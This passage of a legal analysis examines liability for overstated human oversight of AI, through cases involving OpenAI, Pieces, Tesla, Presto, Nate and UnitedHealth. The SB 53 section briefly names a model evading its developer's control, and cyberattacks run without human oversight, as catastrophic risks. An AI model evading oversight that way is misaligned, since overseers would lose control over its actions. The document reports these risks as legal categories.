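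The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, repayment of money gained unlawfully and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. A court could grant much of this by finding that the testing was dangerous. The ruling would then give companies little guidance on what they may claim about oversight.

Other states have focused more on OpenAI's customers. Vinyas mentions suits by Florida, Texas and a group of eight states, most of which allege that OpenAI should have told ChatGPT's users about the incidents. Florida sued before the Hugging Face attack, originally alleging that the company falsely assured users that its product was safe (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

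### Whether statements about internal testing are marketing

OpenAI could object that it was not advertising anything. Nobody can buy an experimental model, and a description of a laboratory's security differs from a product page that offers "expert oversight on every agreement". Some of the statements may also have appeared in technical reports written for researchers and governments.

The Unfair Competition Law is broad enough to meet part of this objection. It covers fraudulent business practices as well as advertising, and an attorney general need only show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public, without proving intent or that any customer relied on it.

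The constitutional protection of free speech is a more serious obstacle, since it allows the government much less control over public debate than over commercial speech. The leading California case is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered criticism of conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and university officials. A Californian sued, alleging that the answers contained falsehoods. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate about globalisation. The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the statements were commercial speech because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included buyers, in order to promote its sales. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without deciding the question, and the parties settled.

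A company's statements about how it tests its AI resemble Nike's statements about how its suppliers made shoes, because both describe a process that customers never see but may care about. If OpenAI wrote a blog post for business customers about how carefully it tests its models, the post would probably count as commercial speech under *Kasky*. Testimony to a legislature probably would not, and a technical safety report is somewhere in between. Companies publish such reports when they launch products, and some corporate buyers presumably read them before signing a contract.

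Materiality is harder to establish here than for the hospital program. A hospital cares whether a clinician checked the summary its doctor is reading, but someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday may never think about the security of an unreleased model. The people most affected by a failure may not be customers, which is perhaps why California also pleaded public nuisance.

A company's safety framework is also difficult to treat as a misleading claim, because much of it describes what the company intends to do. A company that breaks its plan has not necessarily misled anyone. It has misled people if it never meant to follow the plan, or if it kept telling them it was following the plan after it had stopped.

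### SB 53 and false statements about safety

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and restricts certain statements by AI developers, whether or not they are marketing. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Large developers, defined as those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

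The law bans two kinds of materially false or misleading statement:

- No developer covered by the law may make one about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.
- A large developer may not make one about whether it has implemented, or is complying with, its own framework.

Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The first ban could therefore cover a claim that people constantly supervise the testing of a model with advanced hacking abilities, but it would not cover a claim that experts check the recipes a company's chatbot gives.

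A developer's statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes that staff are watching every test, but has never asked, might meet the first condition and fail the second. The exception still gives developers more protection than the Unfair Competition Law, under which an honest mistake can be a violation.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is 400 times the ordinary maximum of $2,500 per violation under California's older law, so SB 53 allows a larger penalty for a single false statement. The older law could cost a company more if a court counts each person who received the statement as a separate violation.

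California appears not to have invoked SB 53 in its November suit against OpenAI. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and Vinyas lists no SB 53 violation among the claims. This is a little surprising because an alleged failure to carry out the monitoring described in a published framework is close to what the law was written for. The attorney general may have wanted to avoid arguments about good faith and about whether the incidents involved catastrophic risk, and he might still add the claim.

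An earlier accusation shows how such arguments could be made. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the model was the first OpenAI had placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the Preparedness Framework as requiring special safeguards against misbehaviour by any model in that category, and said OpenAI did not seem to have them.

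OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which this model had not shown. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

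OpenAI was accused mainly of not following its framework, which is a separate violation from making a false statement about it. But OpenAI also insisted that it had complied, which is a statement of the kind SB 53 covers, and an ambiguous framework would make the good-faith exception easier to claim. OpenAI also relied on human review in its defence, saying that indirect tests of autonomy had supported its conclusion and that "internal expert judgments", including those of its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed it. A regulator could ask what those experts examined, especially since OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

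The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action appears to have followed the accusation.

### Texas and Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software very like the invented hospital program. The software drafts clinical notes and summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced what he called a first-of-its-kind settlement with Pieces over the software's advertised accuracy.

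Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. A hallucination is false or misleading output from an AI model. The two figures are equal. Paxton alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product.

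Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. It said that the industry had no standard for classifying the risk of hallucinations in clinical summaries, and that it had spent several years building its own system. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive how the system worked:

1. The system picks summaries at random for review.
2. A second AI compares them with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination.
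3. A physician reviews the flagged summaries, corrects any severe hallucinations and comments on the changes.

If the second AI flags only half of the severe hallucinations in the sample, the physician won't see the other half, and the measured rate will be half the true one. Even if a reviewer read every sampled summary and found no severe hallucinations, the sample would need to contain about 300,000 summaries to give 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 100,000. It is not publicly known whether Pieces had evidence on that scale.

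Texas challenged the accuracy figures and did not allege that the reviewing physicians were missing or careless. Pieces described the physicians' work while defending its numbers. The case is therefore a precedent on falsely precise claims about AI output, and only indirectly on claims of human oversight.

The settlement also bars Pieces from misrepresenting its products' accuracy, its testing methods or its monitoring procedures, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*. A false claim that physicians check every summary would probably violate this term. If Pieces advertises a metric about its AI's output, it must also explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it. Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, though a hospital may then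 learn less about the method.

Pieces also agreed to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products, including risks to patients, and about misuses that could make errors more likely. It had to document the data and models used in training.

Pieces paid nothing under the settlement, which lasts five years, though the company could ask to end it after one. Because the settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, no court decided whether the figures were wrong. Pieces complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the settlement, which the company said contained no evidence of danger to the public.

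### Tesla and the word "Supervised"

Licensing agencies can police advertising too. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both names referred to driver-assistance systems that could steer, brake and accelerate but needed an attentive driver. The DMV also objected to advertising that described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

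Tesla had not promised that its own staff would watch the road, but its product names exaggerated what the car could do and so played down the work left to the driver, who can kill someone by doing it badly. Growth Cave allegedly played down its customers' work in the same way with its course software.

Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers had to stay attentive, and argued that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting. The DMV argued that the warnings contradicted the names and did not stop them from being misleading. The FTC takes a similar view of fine print that conflicts with a headline. In 2024, while the case was pending, Tesla began calling the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

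An administrative law judge found that Tesla's marketing had broken state law and proposed a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension took effect. In February 2026 the DMV dropped the suspension, announcing that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Tesla sued the DMV that month to overturn the finding of false advertising. Unlike DoNotPay or Pieces, Tesla had fought its case to a decision, though the decision came from an agency rather than a court.

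"Supervised" is a clear improvement, but it leaves unclear who supervises. In a car this is fairly obvious, because the buyer is behind the wheel. A vendor of "supervised" AI summaries would have to specify whose clinicians supervise, for example by writing "your doctors must check every summary".

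## Securities law and statements to investors about human involvement

Companies also describe the human role in their products to investors. American securities law prohibits misleading investors, whether in a start-up's slides for venture capitalists or in a listed company's filings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the law, and investors can bring some claims themselves.

### What the SEC or an investor must prove

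The statement must be false or, as under Section 5, a misleading half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. A company therefore risks little under that provision if it never mentions who checks its AI. But it tells a half-truth if it assures investors that "clinicians review our summaries" without disclosing that they read only 2% of them.

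The statement must also be material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors and customers may care about different things. A hospital wants to know whether a nurse will catch a missing penicillin allergy, while a shareholder mainly wants to know how the nurse affects the company's costs, sales and legal risks.

The required state of mind depends on the provision. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933 prohibits obtaining money or property through a materially misleading statement in the offer or sale of securities, and the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that negligence is enough. Rule 10b-5, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, requires intent or recklessness. Recklessness here means something close to intent, such as ignoring an obvious danger that investors will be misled.

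Suppose the operations team at the company that sells the summary program cuts clinician review to a 2% sample. Six months later, during a share offering, the company tells investors that clinicians review every summary. If the chief executive reused an old description without checking it, the SEC could probably prove negligence and bring a claim under Section 17(a)(2). If the chief executive had read the memo announcing the cut, Rule 10b-5 would apply as well.

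Most courts do not let private investors sue under Section 17(a). Under Rule 10b-5, investors must also prove that they relied on the statement and that the deception caused their loss. Their claim is easier to prove if the statement appeared in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes the company liable to buyers of those shares for a material misstatement, even if the company took reasonable care.

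### Presto's order takers

Presto, which makes the drive-through ordering system Presto Voice, went public in September 2022 by merging with a listed shell company. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc.* (2025) is a settled order, so Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Until that September, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology belonging to another company, Hi Auto, although Presto's filings called it "our technology". Presto then began installing its own version, which worked like this:

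1. Software turned the customer's speech into text.
2. A worker at an off-site location, such as one in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order.
3. Software turned the confirmation into speech for the customer.

In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that Presto Voice eliminated "human order taking". At the time, Presto's own technology was designed to rely on a worker and could not process any order without one. A more advanced version did not reach its first restaurants until June 2023, and it still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders.

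Presto had made the same claim while it was using only Hi Auto's technology. The SEC found that Presto lacked an adequate basis for the claim because the company did not know in detail what the technology could do or how many people supported it. The SEC did not say how much human help the technology needed. A company that repeats a supplier's assurance that "experts check everything" could also lack an adequate basis for its claim.

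Presto also told investors that it had "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants and "non-intervention" rates above 95%, using the two terms interchangeably. Both rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that a worker in Manila typed from beginning to end counted as free of intervention if nobody at the restaurant had to help.

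| What Presto disclosed | Whose involvement counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Orders without intervention, as reported in January 2023 | Restaurant staff | Above 95% |
| Orders without intervention on Presto's own technology, as reported in December 2023 | Restaurant staff | 85% on average |
| Orders needing intervention, original version | Off-site workers | 100% |
| Orders needing intervention, pilot version | Off-site workers | About 70% |

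Executives saw the problem at the time. In October 2022, one told colleagues not to speak of an "automation rate" with customers "because it infers no supervision which isn't true". Workers were doing more than supervising, since they typed in every order. In January 2023, another executive objected that Presto was giving investors a figure above 95% while the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

The same workers could have been advertised as a safeguard. In internal messages, executives called them "HITL", for humans in the loop, and one wrote that with them "accuracy is not a major concern". When Presto disclosed the workers in October 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, it said that they would "enter, review, validate and correct" orders to ensure accuracy. This makes the workers sound like quality control, but entering orders was the job the AI was supposed to do. In November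 Presto said that over 70% of orders required human intervention. It corrected this disclosure in December, explaining that the figure came from the few pilot locations and that the share was 100% at most others.

The SEC's evidence that the human work was material came from an analyst who covered Presto's shares. The analyst had understood the reported rates to exclude any human intervention, did not learn the truth until November 2023, and would have considered it material when rating the stock. The order also cited an asset manager and an investment bank on materiality, but their evidence concerned Presto's small number of deployments, its lack of patents and its dependence on Hi Auto. There was therefore fairly little evidence specific to human labour, but Presto had made automation its main selling point to investors and would have struggled to argue that they did not care about it.

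The SEC charged Presto under Section 17(a)(2), which requires only negligence. The executives' messages might have supported a charge of recklessness, but the lesser charge is common in settlements.

The SEC also found that Presto had no disclosure controls, the procedures for getting information from the staff who have it to the managers who decide what to disclose in a company's public reports. From September 2022 to December 2024, Presto had no established process for drafting, reviewing or approving these reports, and nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. This is a separate violation, and it may be the most useful part of the order for companies that claim human oversight. If the summary company were listed and cut its clinical review to a 2% sample, working controls would ensure that whoever was preparing the next annual report learned of the cut before copying in "clinicians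 review every summary".

Presto paid no civil penalty, as the legal blog The D&O Diary noted. The SEC said it had considered Presto's financial condition, cooperation and corrected disclosures. Its financial condition probably mattered a good deal, because Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024 and then moved to delist them.

### Investment advisers and evidence on demand

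Investment advisers, who manage money or give investment advice for a fee, face a stricter rule about evidence. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) merged the older rules on their advertising into a single rule. According to the law firm Chapman, an adviser may not make a material statement of fact under this rule without a reasonable basis for believing that it can substantiate the statement whenever the SEC asks. Thomson Reuters reports that if the adviser cannot produce the evidence, SEC examiners will presume that it never had a reasonable basis.

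This rule resembles the FTC's reasonable basis theory, except that the SEC routinely inspects the advisers it registers and can ask for the evidence during an inspection. If an automated adviser advertises that "a qualified human reviews every portfolio change", an examiner could pick fifty changes and ask who reviewed each one and when. If the firm had no records, the SEC could act without proving that the reviews never took place. A firm making such a claim would be wise to save its evidence on the day the advertisement appears. The rule does not cover ordinary AI vendors, so it would not apply to the summary company.

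The SEC (2024) applied the rule in its first two AI-washing cases, which it settled in March 2024. One was against Delphia, a Toronto-based adviser that had claimed to use its clients' data to make its AI smarter, so that it could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia lacked the capabilities it claimed. According to Thomson Reuters, Delphia had admitted to examiners in July 2021 that it had never used client data this way, and it then created a compliance post and hired two outside consultants. The SEC nevertheless found that misleading statements continued until 2023. Many were material because Delphia had told clients that the use of their data set it apart from other advisers. A company that advertises human review as its main advantage over competitors would create the same kind of evidence against itself.

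Global Predictions, of San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC objected that the firm "could not substantiate" its claims about AI, according to *SEC Announces First-Ever Enforcement Actions for "AI Washing"* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The commentary adds that one of the provisions both firms violated requires only negligence.

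Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings. The Logic reported that a Delphia executive later called the SEC's announcement "more of a marketing stunt". He conceded that some marketing sentences had wrongly suggested the use of client data, but said the firm had been running advanced machine learning models throughout. If so, the SEC acted against Delphia for misdescribing its AI's inputs even though the AI was real. A firm with real human reviewers could face similar action for exaggerating what they review.

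### Nate's purchasing assistants

Nate sold an app that was supposed to complete online purchases with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, faces both a civil suit and a criminal prosecution, and has pleaded not guilty. In its civil complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that he raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI made the purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered them by hand. One of his presentations described Nate as "able to transact online without human intervention".

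In early 2020, an employee of a venture capital fund asked about Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get ...". Saniger allegedly replied that, looking at "the automation piece only", the success rate was 93% to 97% if users represented the entire world, and over 99% for Nate's target audience. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time.

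The SEC says this reply implied that most purchases needed no human. The defence might argue that the reply, with all its assumptions, estimated how the technology would perform rather than reported how orders were being filled, but the question was about "today". In June 2021, as Nate was completing a larger fundraising round, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

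The SEC also alleges that Saniger staged the product's performance. It says that engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and that workers prioritized orders from a "VIP" list of potential investors. A company that knows which orders are tests can therefore mislead a buyer who tests the product about the human role as easily as one who reads a brochure.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also says in its press release, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a "trade secret". If prosecutors can prove this, it would be strong evidence of intent, because the investor could have found the answer to their question on the dashboard. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire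 fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

Saniger's use of the phrase "humans-in-the-loop" is part of the alleged deception. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that after a news article questioned Nate's technology in June 2022, Saniger said the company relied on humans-in-the-loop only for payment risks, labelling data, training and "edge cases". These are all ordinary uses of the term. If the allegations are true, he used it to make a workforce that did nearly everything sound like a small support team.

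MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Saniger had pleaded not guilty and could live in Spain on a $250,000 bond. The SEC's suit moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him there under an international treaty. Quinn Emanuel wrote that, as of June 2026, the criminal court expected pretrial motions in September and had set a conference for 5 November. Neither case appears to have reached a verdict by early December. Quinn Emanuel considers this the first AI-disclosure case to head towards trial rather than settlement, so it may produce the first contested ruling on how far liability for AI washing extends.

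### Why investors are usually deceived about hidden labour

Presto and Nate both hid their use of human workers because investors in a young technology company pay for future growth. A company whose software fills orders can serve ten times as many customers without paying ten times the wages, but if contractors fill the orders, wages grow along with sales. The SEC makes this point when it says that Nate's description of its neural networks would have mattered to investors because it indicated how "advanced and scalable" the technology was.

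Quinn Emanuel compares Nate with Theranos, a blood-testing company from before the AI boom. Theranos told investors that its own analyser could run a wide range of tests, but it processed most samples on modified commercial machines. In both cases, investors thought they were buying a technology but got an ordinary process that any competitor could copy.

A large team of human reviewers looks like a cost to investors, so an executive who wants to impress them has more reason to hide human workers than to invent them. Customers, however, may pay extra for human review, so companies are tempted to exaggerate it mostly in sales material.

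### Whether the same reasoning reaches overstated supervision

Section 17(a)(2) and Rule 10b-5 can apply to companies that overstate human involvement as well as to those that overstate automation. The difficulty is proving materiality, and the hypothetical summary program shows how the SEC could do it. Suppose the program produces two million summaries a year, and a nurse who costs $60 an hour needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would cost $6 million a year, while checking 2% costs $120,000. If the company checks only 2% but tells investors that nurses check everything, they will assume that its reported profit already includes the $6 million expense. They will then overestimate what the company could earn if nurses did check every summary. The difference is plainly material for a company with $10 million in annual profit. For one with $5 billion it probably isn't, at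 least on cost alone.

The review could also matter to investors because, if its absence was discovered, hospitals might cancel contracts, patients might sue over missed allergies, and a regulator might intervene. A company that told investors its human reviewers kept these risks low, while employing hardly any, would be hiding the risks as well as the shortage of reviewers.

The SEC brought a similar case about physical safety in 2022, when it sued Vale, a Brazilian mining company. It alleged that Vale had obtained fraudulent stability certificates for its dams and misled investors about their safety before one collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale agreed in 2023 to pay $55.9 million. The certificates were supposed to mean that qualified people had checked the dams, much as "clinician-reviewed" is supposed to mean the same of a summary. The analogy is weaker for an AI product whose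 failures are minor or rare, since investors might reasonably ignore them.

Invented test results could also support a fraud case. Quinn Emanuel describes the case of Kubient, an advertising technology company that told investors how well its AI had detected fraudulent advertising views in real data. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no real data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and received a sentence of a year and a day. A company that invented a figure for the share of errors its human reviewers catch would be doing much the same thing.

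A misleading claim can support a securities lawsuit even if it doesn't appear in a document written for investors. In a 1998 case about the drug maker Carter-Wallace, a federal appeals court held that detailed advertisements in medical journals could support a lawsuit under Rule 10b-5, because market professionals might use them to value the company. An analyst could likewise use a listed vendor's technical page about its clinical review. A lawsuit based on a three-word banner slogan would be harder to support.

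None of the SEC cases described here punished a company for overstating how closely people supervise its AI. Securities law allows such a case, but the first company to face one would have good grounds to contest it.

### Vague praise, opinions and plans

A company could first argue that its statement was puffery. Securities plaintiffs often lose on this point when a company has described its safeguards in general terms. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors complained that the health insurer had claimed to have policies and procedures for complying with the law, when regulators had found serious compliance failures. A federal appeals court held that the statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. "We maintain robust human oversight of our AI" sounds similarly generic, but an investor can take "A licensed clinician approves each summary before release" as a description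 of what happens.

The company might also frame the claim as an opinion, such as "we believe our human oversight is effective". In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the Court added that an opinion can mislead if it leaves out facts about how the speaker formed it. Its example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A company that believes in its oversight but has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch is in a similar position. It would have a better defence if it had tested the reviewers and drawn an optimistic conclusion from mixed results.

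The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields many forward-looking statements from private suits if the company adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. This protection would often cover "We expect to have clinicians reviewing every summary by 2028" but not "Clinicians review every summary," which describes the present. It does not apply to initial public offerings or SEC enforcement actions, and it would not cover a private start-up like Nate.

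Risk warnings to investors must also be honest. A company that says its reviewers "may" miss serious errors, when it knows they have been missing such errors for months, presents an existing problem as a possibility. Some courts treat such a warning as a half-truth.

### Enforcement and private suits in 2026

The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors. His main concern was whether companies are accurate about what matters to shareholders, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Reuters did not name any company under examination. SEC staff had already said in 2024 guidance that they would consider whether companies have a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects, but the guidance created no new duties.

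In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI. The recommendation is not binding, but if the SEC adopted it, many more companies would have to make formal statements about human oversight. Directors who receive a quarterly briefing, however, have little direct involvement with the product's output.

Some of the AI cases that the SEC brought in 2026 concern plain scams. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports that in October the SEC sued over a supposed AI trading platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors while its operators posed as advisers at well-known firms. Another suit concerned $12.3 million raised for AI trading bots. According to AltsWire's *SEC Charges Texas Man With $12.3 Million Crypto Trading Fraud*, the defendant allegedly spent about 3% of the money on cryptocurrency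 and used no bots to trade it. These cases give little indication of how the SEC would treat a real company that uses the phrase "human in the loop" too loosely.

Examinations may matter more for investment advisers. The law firm Goodwin, quoted on the website Nexairi Mentis, said that under the SEC's 2026 priorities AI oversight would be "a component of virtually all examinations going forward". In July the SEC created a new post covering AI and examinations. Nicodemus (2026), in *By creating a new AI and exams position*, saw this as a possible sign of more cases under the marketing rule.

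Private investors have been more active than the SEC. *AI-Washing Liability* (Sneider, 2026) cites a Stanford database that had identified 53 AI-related securities class actions by mid-2025, with new filings doubling each year. It gives a median settlement of $11.5 million, far more than Delphia and Global Predictions paid together. But "AI-related" is a broad category, and the number of suits that concern human involvement can't be determined from the total. Shareholders also tend to sue after a sharp fall in the share price, so a false claim of human review may not lead to a class action until an unreviewed error is serious enough to make the news.

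## Customers who were promised a human decision

A customer whose contract promises human review can claim for breach of contract without proving that the company deceived anyone. The customer must show that the company made a binding promise and broke it, and usually that the breach caused a loss.

Suppose the hospital's contract for the summary program says "A nurse employed by the vendor will check every summary before delivery." Then half the nurses fall ill, and for two weeks the vendor sends out unchecked summaries. The vendor intended to keep the promise when it signed, so the FTC would have trouble calling the promise deceptive. But the vendor still breached the contract, starting with the first unchecked summary.

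In other ways a contract claim is narrower than a consumer protection claim. The FTC can act on the net impression of a web page, but the hospital must point to a term in its contract, which a court will then interpret. The right to sue also belongs mainly to the parties, so a patient whose summary nobody checked usually could not enforce the vendor's promise to the hospital.

### UnitedHealth's promise to its members

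The leading case is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs are members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, or the estates of members who have died. These plans are a private alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people.

UnitedHealth told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions on the care they receive. This statement appeared in the Evidence of Coverage, the document setting out each plan's terms, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that a program called nH Predict took over those decisions. The program compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs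 say employees had to follow the estimate or risk losing their jobs.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the insurance industry's practices, but he corrects a popular claim about the case, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of appeals and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. UnitedHealth disputes the allegations.

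### Why most claims failed and the contract claims survived

Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans override most state law, an effect that lawyers call preemption. Until 2003 they overrode only state laws that were inconsistent with them, but Congress removed that condition. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that a state-law claim fails if it regulates the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrates that standard's purpose. Five of the seven claims failed this test:

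- For unjust enrichment, the court would have had to decide what care UnitedHealth should have paid for, which Medicare rules already define.
- For insurance bad faith, it would have had to decide whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable.
- The three claims based on Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes would have required insurers to use reasonable standards when evaluating claims. Medicare rules already govern how insurers make these decisions.

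The UnitedHealth members brought their California claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general later invoked against OpenAI. They lost this consumer protection claim without any ruling on whether the company had misled them.

The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied covenant of good faith survived. The covenant is an unwritten term that forbids each party to deprive the other of the contract's benefits. Tunheim reasoned that to decide these claims, the court only had to compare what UnitedHealth had written with what it did. The law firm DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025) explains that this separated how UnitedHealth made its decisions from whether each denial was right.

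Members must normally complete a four-level appeals process before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them because they alleged that they faced irreparable harm and that the process was impossible to finish. They said that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the end of the process.

UnitedHealth Group asked for permission to seek reconsideration, arguing in its *Letter from Defendants* (2025) that the sentence about clinical staff and physicians tracks a Medicare regulation, so a claim based on it regulates the same subject. The objection is serious because a company could otherwise face state-law liability for repeating a federal rule in its paperwork. The best reply is that UnitedHealth chose to make the promise. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995),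 when it allowed passengers to enforce an airline's own commitments despite a broad federal ban on state regulation of airlines. Tunheim refused UnitedHealth's request in June 2025 but confirmed that the plaintiffs could sue only over breaches of the plan documents. UnitedHealth still pleads preemption as a defence, and an appeals court might accept it.

### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

UnitedHealth next proposed limiting the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in decisions about the named plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused. In her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, she ruled on what the company had to disclose.

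| Subject | UnitedHealth had to produce | UnitedHealth could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on its design, purpose and use, and the names of its developers | Source code, rules, data and underlying medical guidelines |
| Claims handling | Policies and training on skilled nursing facilities, back to January 2017 | The same for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, where it does not use the tool |
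| Money | Documents on its purchase of naviHealth, which runs nH Predict, to handle these claims, and on expected savings | Its general revenue, profits and value |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and the board's membership | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

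UnitedHealth also had to identify the staff involved in denying coverage to 300 potential class members, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary of the order, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

UnitedHealth had objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict. Elkins wanted the earlier records for comparison. She cited a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. The rise is circumstantial evidence at best, since the company might have had other reasons to become stricter. The staff records could be more revealing. Potter writes that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and that staff who missed it could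 be disciplined. If the records confirm this, UnitedHealth will find it harder to argue that its clinicians were free to disagree with the tool.

In *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, Chipman and Graham (2026) advise insurers to make sure their workflows support any promise of clinician involvement. ArentFox Schiff expects most of the material UnitedHealth produced to stay confidential, so the public may never see it.

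### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth's position is that physicians made every denial and nH Predict only supported care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process in skilled nursing facilities as follows:

1. nH Predict estimates how long the patient will stay and what help they will need afterwards.
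2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan the discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing whether the stay is still medically necessary.
3. At each review, the coordinator gathers records from the facility and either approves more care or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators cannot deny coverage.
4. The medical director, a licensed physician, examines the patient's clinical information and decides "without relying on nH Predict".

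naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors. If they work as UnitedHealth describes, the company has probably kept its promise. It told members who makes the decisions, and never said that those people would work without software. Tunheim noted that the plan documents did not mention AI, but silence about a tool is not a promise to avoid it.

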